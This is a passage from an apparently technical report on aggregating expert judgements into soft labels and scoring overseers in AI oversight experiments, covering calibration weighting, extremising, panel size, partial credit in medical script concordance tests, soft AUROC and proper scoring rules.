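This finding may not carry over fully to multiple-choice items. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite research in which people were markedly overconfident about numerical ranges but showed little general overconfidence on questions with two options. They still did not ask annotators for numerical confidences. Their annotators looked at images of handwritten digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. In one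 version of the label, a "yes" counts as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5, and each person's values are scaled to sum to 1. Someone who answers "yes" for 1 and "unsure" for 7 therefore contributes 0.67 and 0.33. Unlike a single forced vote, this format also lets people accept more than one answer.

Cooke's classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991, deals with overconfidence by testing the experts. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers calibration questions from their own field, usually about ten, whose true values the organisers know. The expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the 95th. The expert's accuracy score is the p-value from a statistical test, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would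 deviate from this pattern at least as much by chance.

The score falls quickly as an expert's ranges miss more true values. With ten questions, an expert who misses one scores about 0.7 if the rest are spread evenly around the medians. Missing four lowers the score to about 0.1, and missing six to about 0.002. The model multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's estimates are, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, and uses the products as weights in an average. An expert who misses one value can therefore get several hundred times the weight of an equally precise colleague who misses six, and in practice the average may reflect only two or three people. Nane and Cooke also say that with so few questions the test is only approximate and can detect only large differences between experts, though they think such differences are usually present.

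Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, treat it as established that giving accurate forecasters more weight beats simple averaging. For multiple-choice items, the designer can similarly use an expert's record on settled questions to adjust their stated confidences. If answers that an expert gave 90% turn out right 70% of the time, the designer replaces 0.9 with 0.7. However, contested items are probably harder than settled ones, so an expert who is well calibrated on settled questions may still be overconfident on contested ones, where the label matters most.

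### Pushing the average outward

Even when every expert is well calibrated, their average forecast may be too cautious. Suppose a box holds two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random, and two experts forecast whether its next flip will be heads. Each has privately seen a different earlier flip of that coin, and both flips came up heads.

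An expert who has seen one head gives the heads-leaning coin a probability of 0.8, so the chance that the next flip is heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Both experts report 0.68, so the average of their reports is also 0.68. Someone who had seen both flips would give the heads-leaning coin a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94, and the next flip a 0.76 chance of heads. The average therefore leaves out part of what the experts know between them.

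The extremised mean corrects for this by pushing the average away from one half, commonly by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. Here the average gives odds of 2.125 to 1, and raising them to a power of about 1.56 gives 3.25 to 1, a probability of 0.76.

However, if both experts had watched the same flip, 0.68 would already be the right answer. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) makes the same point with a fair coin and a two-headed one. When two forecasters each report a 2/3 probability that the chosen coin is two-headed, the correct combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. The reports alone are not enough to determine which case applies. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as the difference between averaging the experts' evidence and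 adding it up.

One half is also often the wrong point to push the average away from. Each expert's forecast already includes what everyone knew at the start, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that the combined forecast should count this shared knowledge only once. The average should therefore move away from the base rate, the probability someone would give before seeing any particular evidence. In an example from *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Pushing that average away from one half would lower it, but it should rise because the experts have evidence that rain is more likely than usual.

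With four options, the natural base rate is often 0.25. If the experts' average probabilities are 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, raising each to the power 1.5 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.41, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18. The leading answer correctly rises, even though it started below one half.

How far to extremise the average depends on the panel. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), extremising usually improves average forecasts, but teams of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) often need very little, because each member already uses most of the available information. Forecasters who rated their own expertise highly also needed less. Overconfidence is another reason to extremise less, since an overconfident panel's average may already be too extreme. In an oversight experiment, the experts usually read the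 same question and supporting material, so their evidence overlaps heavily. The plain average is probably the better default unless the designer has enough settled items to estimate the power from data.

### Using a model's uncertainty instead

Experts are expensive, while a language or vision model will produce a probability for every answer almost for free. Pavlovic and colleagues tested whether such probabilities match human uncertainty. One of their two data sets was Ambiguous-MNIST, whose makers blended pairs of digits into unclear images and labelled them using a model's probabilities. New human annotators, about six per image, disagreed with the model's top label on about 33% of images. On MNIST, the standard set of real handwritten digits, the annotators' top answer differed from the original label on only about 3%.

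Pavlovic and colleagues then trained small image classifiers on each kind of label. On the ambiguous images that divided people, their most capable classifier's distance from the human distribution was 0.48 when trained on human soft labels, 0.91 when trained on the human majority vote, and 1.61 when trained on the model's labels. This comparison favours the human labels because the classifiers were also scored against human answers. The 33% figure is more direct evidence that the model labelled the images differently from people.

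Labelling digits is very different from making expert judgements, and one older method of generating labels is weak evidence of what current language models could do. Oversight experiments still call for particular caution, because if one model writes the label and a similar model acts as the overseer, the two may make the same mistakes, which would raise the overseer's score.

### How many experts

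Kohli's experiment is the most detailed so far on how many annotators a label needs, although its annotators were crowd workers. Kohli built labels from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 annotators and measured how much of the benefit of using 100 each smaller group provided. For matching the distribution of answers, 3 annotators provided 81% of the benefit and 10 provided 91%. For identifying which items divide people, 3 provided 51%, 10 provided 74%, 20 provided 89% and 50 provided 98%. About 10 annotators were therefore enough to match distributions, but telling contested items from clear ones took 20 to 50. The share of the most popular answer stabilizes with fewer votes than the shares of less popular answers.

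These thresholds are probably too low for scoring overseers. Kohli's models learned from more than 2,000 items, which smooths out the noise in any single label. Scoring an overseer against each item's own label doesn't smooth out that noise. Kohli also compared the labels directly, correlating disagreement among a few annotators with disagreement among all 100. The correlation was 0.44 with three annotators, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. Three experts therefore give a poor indication of whether an item is contested, and ten give only a fair one. Script concordance tests, a kind of medical exam that scores students against a panel, typically use 10 to 20 experts.

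### More experts or more items

A designer with money for 1,000 expert answers could ask one expert about each of 1,000 items, or ten experts about each of 100. If the experiment reports only an average score, in which overseers earn the vote share of the answer they choose, more items are better. Let V be the variance of the overseer's true score from item to item, and W the average variance that comes from which expert happens to answer. With N items and K different experts on each, the variance of the average score is

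(V + W/K) / N

If V is 0.04 and W is 0.16, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 items and one expert per item, and 2.4 points with 100 items and ten experts per item.

Two studies of human ratings found that a fixed number of ratings is more useful when spread across more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of half as many. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used the votes already seen on an item to predict the rest of its panel's votes in three collections of emotion labels. A second additional vote improved the predictions by less than half as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget across items did better than concentrating it on fewer items, and 14 of the differences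 were statistically significant.

Scores that depend on the whole distribution of ratings call for more raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between two AI systems, one made slightly worse, to find the smallest total number of ratings that reliably detected the difference. On every data set, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. In a summary of that work, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for measuring agreement with the majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. An earlier simulation study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), found that measuring the average distance between a system's ratings and people's required at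 least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items.

Those simulations treated every answer as coming from a new person, but a specialist panel usually answers many or all of the items. If one of ten experts is unusually strict, that affects the whole experiment, and adding items does not average it out. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the simulations while tracking who gave each rating. For toxic comments, the number of ratings needed to compare systems on majority-vote accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. When systems were compared on the average distance between distributions, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for the same comments and from 40 to 100 for chatbot conversations.

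Oversight experiments also pay for much more than expert answers. Each new item needs a question, a debate or other protocol, and overseers to judge it. If an item costs R times as much as one expert's answer, and each item gets different experts, the most efficient number of experts per item is

K = √(R × W / V)

With the variances above and an item that costs as much as 25 expert answers, K is ten.

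## Giving credit for a single answer: expected accuracy and partial credit

Most oversight experiments ask the overseer to name one answer. When an item has a soft label, the simplest score for that answer is the probability the label assigns to it. Expected accuracy is this probability averaged over all items. It estimates how often the overseer is right only if the labels are calibrated. If the labels are raw shares of expert votes, it measures agreement with the expert panel.

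Mode-normalised credit divides the votes for the chosen answer by the votes for the most popular answer, which therefore always earns full credit, however narrow its lead. On the invented item with ten experts, the two scores are:

| Answer | Votes | Expected accuracy | Mode-normalised credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank B above D, whereas a hard key marks both as equally wrong. The two scores always rank the answers to a single item in the same order, but they can rank overseers differently across several items. Suppose ten experts split nine to one on one item and four, three and three on another. Overseer X picks the majority answer on the first item and an answer no expert chose on the second. Overseer Y picks the minority answer on the first item and the most popular answer on the second. X scores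 higher on expected accuracy, 0.45 to 0.25, but Y scores higher on mode-normalised credit, 0.56 to 0.50.

Mode-normalised credit also gives random guessing a higher score. A random guess among four options has an expected accuracy of 0.25 on every item, because the label's probabilities sum to 1. Its mode-normalised credit is 0.25 divided by the top answer's share. This gives 0.42 on the invented item and 0.63 on the item that split four, three and three. An average mode-normalised credit of 60% could therefore be no better than guessing if the panel was badly divided. Expected accuracy is probably the better default for oversight experiments, because random guessing scores the same on every item and a one-vote lead on a small panel is a poor reason to give full credit.

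### Why echoing the majority wins

An overseer who always names the most popular answer gets the highest possible score on either measure. If an overseer chooses each answer k with probability r(k), their expected accuracy is the sum of r(k) × q(k). This is a weighted average of the label's probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is 0.6 on the invented item. Mode-normalised credit divides expected accuracy by that largest probability, so the same strategy maximises it too.

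An expert drawn at random from the panel does worse. They choose A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, so their expected accuracy is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46. An overseer who knows only which answer most experts chose would beat the average expert by 14 percentage points.

If the label is calibrated, this is appropriate, because naming the answer most likely to be true is good judgement. If the label is only a set of vote shares, a score above the experts' own shows that the overseer is good at predicting the panel. This happened in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, which also measured how well each rater's completeness scores correlated with the expert panel's consensus. The two AI judges reached correlations of 0.86 and 0.82, above the experts' ceiling of 0.74.

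### Leaving out the expert's own vote

That comparison used a leave-one-out consensus, which compares each expert's scores only with those of the other experts. Otherwise, experts get credit for agreeing with themselves. On the invented item, an expert who chose A agrees with five of the other nine, one who chose B agrees with two, and the one who chose C agrees with none. The average agreement across the ten experts is 0.40. Without leaving anyone out, it would be 0.46, because a panel member drawn at random to compare with an expert would be that same expert one time in ten.

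The error is larger for smaller panels. Three experts who all choose different answers each earn 0.33 if their own votes count and zero if they don't. Overseers never get this bonus because they are not on the panel, so counting the experts' own votes makes overseers look worse by comparison. Mode-normalised credit has the same problem. On the invented item, the experts average 0.77 with their own votes included and 0.70 without them.

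The surest method is to score experts who had no part in making the key. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, using 500 chest X-rays to compare three radiologists with a key set by the majority vote of five others. The paper uses "expected accuracy" in a different sense, to mean the chance that an expert matches the majority answer, and estimates it by that answer's share of the votes (0.6 on the invented item). Its formula predicted that an outside radiologist would match the key on 80% of images for an enlarged heart, 85% for lung opacity and 90% for medical devices. The three radiologists averaged 81%, 86% and 93%.

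Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 mammogram readings, where two doctors had read each case and a third opinion settled disagreements. There was no outside doctor to score, so they simulated one by drawing at random from the labels used to make the answer key. The simulated doctor scored 100% wherever the two doctors had agreed, and matched the formula exactly. As they acknowledge, the simulation guaranteed this result, so this part of the study doesn't show how well a real outside doctor would do.

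They argue that even with soft labels, experts who disagree cannot score well against one another. This is true of a two-option item on which the panel splits evenly, where both answers earn 0.5 and an expert scores the same as someone guessing at random. With more options, experts can still outscore guessers. On the invented item, the expected score is about 0.40 for a new expert and 0.25 for a random guesser.

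### The script concordance test

Medical schools have used mode-normalised credit for decades in the script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues described in 2000 as a way to examine how doctors reason when evidence is incomplete. A "script" is the organised knowledge about an illness that a doctor recalls when meeting a patient. The test measures how closely an examinee's judgements match those of experienced doctors.

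Each item has a short case, a hypothesis and a new piece of information. In an example from *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018), a 63-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. The examinee is thinking of a stroke, and then learns that the woman uses a vaginal oestrogen cream once a day. The examinee marks how this changes the likelihood of a stroke on a scale from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (neither more nor less likely) to +2 (certain or almost certain). Other items ask whether new information makes an investigation or treatment more or less appropriate.

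A panel of doctors answers the same items individually. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) gives an example in which 15 panel members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. Those answers earn 1, 0.13 and about 0.07, while +1 and +2 earn nothing. The examiner reports the average credit as a percentage. The paper calls for at least 15 panel members in a high-stakes examination, though going beyond 20 adds little. It also recommends doctors with broad experience in the field over narrow specialists, because the aim is to compare students with the profession they hope to join.

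In their guidelines, Fournier and colleagues also keep items on which the experts disagree, although examiners usually regard a multiple-choice question as faulty if it divides the experts. They cite evidence that items with some variation in the panel's answers distinguish experienced from inexperienced examinees better than items on which everyone agrees. They exclude items with very wide disagreement, which they regard as noise. This gives oversight researchers a reason to keep moderately contested items, provided that they use partial credit.

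### Do better doctors score higher?

The main evidence for the test is that scores rise with training. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019), in *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, gave the same 40 items to 105 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors training in general practice and 13 experienced general practitioners. Average scores were 64.9, 68.4 and 70.4, and only the gap between the students and the experienced practitioners was statistically significant. In a larger comparison across five year groups, students' average scores rose from 64.0 in their third year to 68.9 in their fourth.

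The 17 specialists on the panel averaged 79.4, well above the general practitioners. If their own votes counted towards the key, some of that lead came from being scored against their own answers. Wan and colleagues also point out that the students had practised the format and were taking a real examination, while nothing depended on the qualified doctors' results. They cite another Australian school where sixth-year students, taking a practice test, scored lower than fifth-year students taking a real one.

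We would expect scores to rise with training if the test measured good reasoning, but also if students gradually picked up their teachers' habits, good and bad. For example, a student who learns an outdated rule that most of the panel still follows will gain marks.

In a later study, *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020), 209 students wrote down their reasons for each answer. The reasoning was sound for 99.6% of answers with full credit and 99.4% of those with partial credit, and faulty for 99.0% of answers with no credit. These figures are less impressive than they look because one researcher judged the reasoning by comparing it with the experts' explanations, so "sound" means much the same as "like the panel's". The researchers had also rewritten or removed any item on which the panel split into two camps or spread evenly over the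 scale.

One item shows how a well-reasoned answer can earn no credit. A man has had stomach pain for three days, and antacids relieve it. The panel's most popular answer was that this makes an endoscopy much less appropriate. Some students assumed that the pain had come back or persisted, concluded that an endoscopy was more appropriate, and got no credit because no panel member had chosen that answer. The researchers rewrote the case to say that the pain was new. Wan and colleagues count only three answers in the study as well reasoned but uncredited, which is hard to reconcile with their account of this item.

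### Who sits on the panel

Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, tested how the choice of experts affects scores. In France, 985 students took a 30-item test in cardiology and emergency medicine, and the researchers analysed the answers of 935. They scored the same answers against three panels of 20: residents (doctors still in specialist training), qualified doctors with less experience, and qualified doctors with more. The median score was 69.1 against the residents, 67.1 against the less experienced doctors and 65.4 against the more experienced ones.

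Students therefore agreed most with the doctors closest to them in training. Peyrony and colleagues call the differences small and suggest that less experienced doctors could serve on panels for student examinations. The average gap was under four points, but when the experienced doctors replaced the residents, most students' scores changed by between a loss of 11.5 points and a gain of 4. With panels of ten, the gap between the medians for residents and experienced doctors grew from 3.7 points to 5.9.

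An average shift of this kind is tolerable in an oversight experiment that only compares two protocols against the same panel. It is a serious problem if the experiment is meant to show how close non-expert overseers have come to experts, because a junior panel would make them look closer. Even a comparison of two protocols could be misleading if one of them led overseers towards the views of the panel's majority group.

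### Answering "no effect" to everything

The best-known criticism of the test comes from Lineberry and colleagues. Lubarsky and colleagues report that Lineberry's team reanalysed an earlier set of results and found that an imaginary examinee who answered 0 to every item would have outscored most of the real examinees. Lineberry and colleagues also found that, on complex and controversial cases, a panel's most popular answer could change over time.

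Suppose, for example, that 15 experts use an ordered scale to rate how a finding affects the likelihood of a diagnosis. Four say it makes the diagnosis less likely (−1), six say it makes no difference (0), and five say it makes the diagnosis more likely (+1). An answer of −1 earns 0.67, 0 earns full credit, and +1 earns 0.83. The experts contradict each other about the direction of the effect, yet an examinee can choose either direction and still earn most of the credit.

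Lineberry and colleagues had used a single test with a panel of only eight members, so Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the calculation on three tests with panels of 16 to 42 members. They also simulated random guessing.

| Test | Real examinees (average) | Always "no effect" | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 51.6 (students), 71.2 (residents) | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 63.6 (students), 70.3 (residents) | 53.2 | 35.9 |
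| General surgery | 68.1 (residents) | 51.7 | 42.6 |

On the radiation oncology test, an imaginary examinee who answered 0 ("no effect") to every question would have scored 52.2, slightly above the 51.6 average for clerks (medical students on clinical placements). If examiners had set the pass mark two standard deviations below the average, as they often do, this examinee would have passed two of the three tests. Real examinees did not seem to be using this strategy, since they chose 0 for only about a quarter of their answers.

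The scoring formula accounts for part of this. A random guesser would get 20% on any five-option test under expected accuracy, but got 36% to 43% on these tests under mode-normalised credit. A score of 52% on these tests is therefore only 9 to 16 points above guessing, compared with 32 points under expected accuracy.

Lubarsky and colleagues propose limiting the number of items on which 0 is the panel's most popular answer. They removed these items from the radiation oncology test one at a time. Once these items made up less than 7% of the test, down from 24%, the "no effect" strategy scored about 34%, more than two standard deviations below the average examinee. The test's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

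Under this rule, examiners must throw away otherwise good items, which leaves gaps in what the test covers. They also lose most of the items that test whether a doctor can recognise irrelevant information, which Lubarsky and colleagues consider one of the test's distinctive strengths. Examinees who learn of the rule can also avoid answering 0. Other researchers found that examinees could also gain by avoiding the two ends of the scale, and that test writers could prevent this by ensuring that an extreme answer was the most popular one on half of the items. With such fixes, test writers must choose items partly by their most popular answers.

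An oversight experiment with four unordered options can avoid this trick by shuffling them, but it will reappear if overseers rate something on a scale, such as how strongly an experiment supports a safety claim. Checking for it takes little work. The designer can calculate in advance what an overseer would score by always giving the same answer, or by guessing, and publish those figures beside the results.

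### Language models on the same test

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a 2025 preprint by McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, presents a benchmark of 750 script concordance questions from ten sets of medical examinations, nine of them previously unreleased. The researchers compared language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors). GPT-4o scored highest of the four models, at 63.6%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons step by step before answering, scored only 58.5%.

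The published version, which covered ten models, appeared in *NEJM AI* later that year. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the paper, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several examinations but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Gemini's score is about what the "no effect" strategy earned on the three tests from the 2018 study, though the questions were different.

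These models are now old, and no scores for the strongest models of 2026 on the 750 questions have turned up. The closest newer results are in *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), whose updated version includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An emergency physician wrote 194 cases based on real patients' records, each with three to five possible diagnoses. New evidence arrives in stages, and the model rates how each piece affects a diagnosis, from −2 to +2. Two other physicians rated the same evidence separately and a third settled their disagreements, so *ER-Reason* scores models against a single consensus answer rather than a soft label.

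Mehandru and colleagues scored the ratings with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises an error in proportion to its distance on the scale. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69. GPT-5.2 did no better when it reasoned at length before answering (0.676 against 0.677). The two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings of the diagnoses correlated at 0.77 with each other, while the best model's correlated at 0.63 with the consensus.

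Models compare much better with doctors on some other tests. Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* describes a study in which o1-preview, which did poorly on script concordance questions, outperformed physicians on several common reasoning tasks. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, reports that newer models generally did better than older ones on its own measure of clinical reasoning. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the top score of 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%. Mehandru and colleagues note that long reasoning has helped models on cases that unfold in stages and have a fixed answer key. Script concordance questions may measure a skill that models lack, or the scoring may penalize the way models answer.

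### Is the models' "overconfidence" an error?

McCoy and colleagues favour the first explanation. PcMED Project quotes them as writing that even leading models show "striking overconfidence", because they give −2 and +2 too often and revise their judgements when new information should change nothing. Models tuned for reasoning did this most. ICT Health's *Study* reports McCoy's view that advanced models also give trivial details too much weight.

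However, "overconfidence" normally means that someone's stated probabilities are too extreme for how often they turn out to be right. In this test, nobody states a probability or finds out whether the patient had the disease. An answer of +2 describes how much more likely a hypothesis became, and the models' answers were extreme only by comparison with the panel's.

Panels rarely choose the ends of the scale. In the French study, only 390 of the 2,250 expert answers (17%) were −2 or +2. Someone who answered +2 to every item would have agreed with a randomly chosen expert about 7% of the time, compared with 30% for someone who always answered 0. Under this kind of scoring, a cautious error usually loses less credit than a bold one. If one expert of 15 chooses −1, four choose 0, eight choose +1 and two choose +2, an examinee who answers 0 earns 0.5 and one who answers +2 earns 0.25.

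The experts may be right to be cautious, or they may dislike the ends of a scale, as many people do on questionnaires. The right answer also depends on how the scale is worded. In Lubarsky and colleagues' example, +2 means "certain or almost certain", while in Wan and colleagues' version it means "much more likely". A finding that multiplies the odds of a rare disease by ten might raise its probability from 1% to 9%, which makes the disease much more likely but still far from certain, so +2 would be right only under the second wording. A benchmark that combines ten sets of examinations could easily contain both wordings.

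Some of the evidence points to real errors. If nearly every expert says that a detail is irrelevant and a model rates it as making a stroke much more likely, the disagreement is not an artifact of the scoring formula. In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on the doctors' answers. They tested whether a diagnosis that a model rated as more likely also moved up the model's own ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistent 97.1% of the time. When it reasoned at length, it chose a rating other than "no effect" far more often (737 times, up from 418) and its consistency fell to 87.4%, so at least some of the extra judgements contradicted its own ranking. This did not happen with every reasoning model, since GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly consistent in both modes.

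The models' preference for extreme answers therefore seems real, but the scores do not show how much of it is a mistake. Researchers could use items for which patient records show how much a finding changes the odds of a disease, and check whether the models overreact or the doctors underreact. They could also ask both the models and the doctors for probabilities.

### Ranking measures in medical imaging

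In medical imaging, a model usually gives each image a score for how likely it is to show a disease, and researchers judge the model by how well the scores rank the images. The most common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It normally needs a hard key, because every image must count as either diseased or healthy.

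Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, use a soft version in which each image counts partly as both. If pᵢ is the label's probability that image i shows the disease, then

soft AUROC = (sum of pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) over all pairs in which the model ranks j above i) / (n⁺ × n⁻)

where n⁺ is the sum of all the pᵢ and n⁻ is the sum of all the (1 − pᵢ). They define soft average precision in the same spirit. Ordinary average precision goes down the model's ranking and averages the share of diseased images found so far, taking the average at each diseased image. The soft version adds up probabilities instead of counting images, and weights each position by the probability of the image there.

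Suppose ten radiologists examine three X-rays. All ten see disease in the first, six see it in the second, and none see it in the third. A majority vote labels the first two positive. A model that ranks the X-rays first, second, third gets an AUROC of 1, and so does a model that ranks them second, first, third. Soft AUROC gives these models 0.89 and 0.71 respectively, and soft average precision gives them 0.925 and 0.725. Even the best order scores less than 1 when the label is uncertain, so soft scores on different sets of images are hard to compare.

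Lionetti and colleagues trained classifiers on top of four standard image-recognition networks and tested them on 13 tasks, three with photographs of skin lesions and ten with chest X-rays. The top network changed on four of the 13 tasks when they used soft AUROC instead of ordinary AUROC, and on five when they used soft average precision instead of ordinary average precision. For example, EfficientNet had the highest ordinary AUROC for detecting an enlarged heart in one collection of X-rays, at 0.752 against 0.717 for VGG-16. VGG-16 had the highest soft AUROC on the same task, at 0.694 against 0.683 for EfficientNet.

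Many of the margins were small. Among ten models from a public leaderboard for the same condition, the leader on ordinary AUROC fell to sixth on the soft version, but was only 0.004 behind the new leader. The labels for the skin lesions also came from groups of students, not dermatologists.

Lionetti and colleagues resampled the annotations 1,000 times to see how much the rankings depended on which annotators took part. Soft average precision gave significantly more stable rankings than the ordinary version on eight of nine tasks, and soft AUROC did so on three of nine. Some of that stability is arithmetic, because when one of eight annotators changes their mind, a soft label moves by an eighth, while a majority label either stays the same or flips. None of these tests used biopsies or later diagnoses, so they cannot show whether the networks that moved into first place are better at finding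 disease.

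## Scoring a stated probability against a distribution

Under partial credit, overseers can name only one answer, so they cannot express doubt. If they instead state a probability for each option, the designer can compare their report with the whole soft label. The choice of score matters because some scores reward overseers for exaggerating.

### Scores that reward honest reports

A scoring rule takes the stated probabilities and the correct answer and returns a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy stated the condition clearly in 1956.

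The two standard proper rules are

Brier score = sum over options of (pₖ − yₖ)²

log score = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

where pₖ is the stated probability of option k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both. Suppose an overseer judges the invented item with ten experts and reports 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.1 for D. If A is the key, the Brier score is 0.36 and the log score is 0.69. If B is the key, they are 0.76 and 1.20, and if C is the key, 1.16 and 2.30.

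With a soft label, the designer averages the penalties for each possible key, weighted by q. The experts split 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the overseer's expected Brier score is 0.56 and the expected log score is 1.01. These are also the average penalties the overseer would get if the designer picked one expert at random and used that expert's vote as the key. Both rules are strictly proper, so the best report is q.

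A designer can reward accurate vote shares with only one vote per item. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to state the probability that people would prefer one AI reply to another. They used 50,000 comparisons with a single vote each and rewarded the models with a Brier or log score. They prove that the best possible model under either reward reports the share of the whole population that prefers the reply, apart from a small limit on extreme values under the log score.

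In their experiment with Gemma-2-9B, the average squared error against ten-vote shares was 0.126 before training, 0.093 after training with the log reward and 0.076 with the Brier reward. Testing with squared error favours the Brier reward, but the Brier-trained model also agreed with the majority more often (87.1% against 85.5%). The votes came from another language model playing different personas, so the results show that the scoring works but not that the trained models can predict people.

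### Splitting the penalty in two

Both expected scores include a part that the overseer cannot avoid. For the log score, adding and subtracting the same quantity gives

−sum of qₖ ln pₖ = (−sum of qₖ ln qₖ) + (sum of qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ))

The first part is the entropy of q, which measures how widely the experts' answers are spread. The second is the KL divergence of the report from q.

For the Brier score, option k is the key with probability qₖ, so its average squared error is

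qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

The qₖ add up to 1, so summing over the options gives

expected Brier score = (sum of (pₖ − qₖ)²) + (1 − sum of qₖ²)

On the invented item, the Brier score of 0.56 is the sum of a squared distance of 0.02 and an unavoidable 0.54. The log score of 1.01 is the sum of a divergence of 0.11 and an entropy of 0.90. The overseer was close to the panel, so nearly all of the penalty comes from disagreement among the experts. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the same split for scoring rules in general.

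On items with two options, researchers often count the squared error of only one option, which halves the Brier score. The table uses this version for an item on which 60% of the experts chose A.

| Probability reported for A | Brier score if A is the hard key | Expected Brier score against q | Squared distance from q | Expected log score | KL divergence from q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
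| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

Of the three reports, 0.9 scores best against the hard key but clearly worst against the soft label, where 0.5 scores almost as well as 0.6.

Researchers use the name "Brier score" for several of these quantities, so published figures are easy to misread. In *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), for example, the "soft Brier score" is the squared distance alone, summed over all options. The report of 0.9 could have a published score of 0.33, 0.66, 0.09 or 0.18, depending on the version.

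### Comparing scores across different items

When two overseers judge the same items, the unavoidable part of the score is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison. When they judge different items, it can reverse the comparison. Suppose one overseer reports 0.6 on items where 60% of experts chose A, and another reports 0.75 on items where 95% did. The first has an expected Brier score of 0.24. The second has about 0.09, which looks much better even though each of the second overseer's reports was 20 percentage points off.

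*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows the same effect in simulated patients whose true risks are known. Forecasts that exactly matched each patient's risk had a median Brier score of 0.054 in one population and 0.168 in another. Adding 0.1 to every forecast in the first population raised the score only to 0.064, so these biased forecasts still scored far better than the perfect ones in the second population.

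This problem arises if an oversight experiment tests debate on one set of questions and a single adviser on another, or if it compares overseers' scores on contested and settled items. Reporting the squared distance or KL divergence avoids it. The full score is still useful when the label is calibrated, because it then estimates the ordinary Brier score overseers would get against the true answers.

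A small distance can also make an overseer look more skilled than they are. If experts split almost evenly on most items, someone who always reports 0.5 will be close to most labels without knowing anything about the questions. Pavlovic and colleagues report results separately for items with and without disagreement, which makes this easier to notice.

Kohli offers a more direct check by adapting a standard breakdown of the Brier score to soft labels. The method groups items by the probability that the overseer stated and splits the average squared distance into three parts:

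squared distance = calibration error − resolution + variation between items

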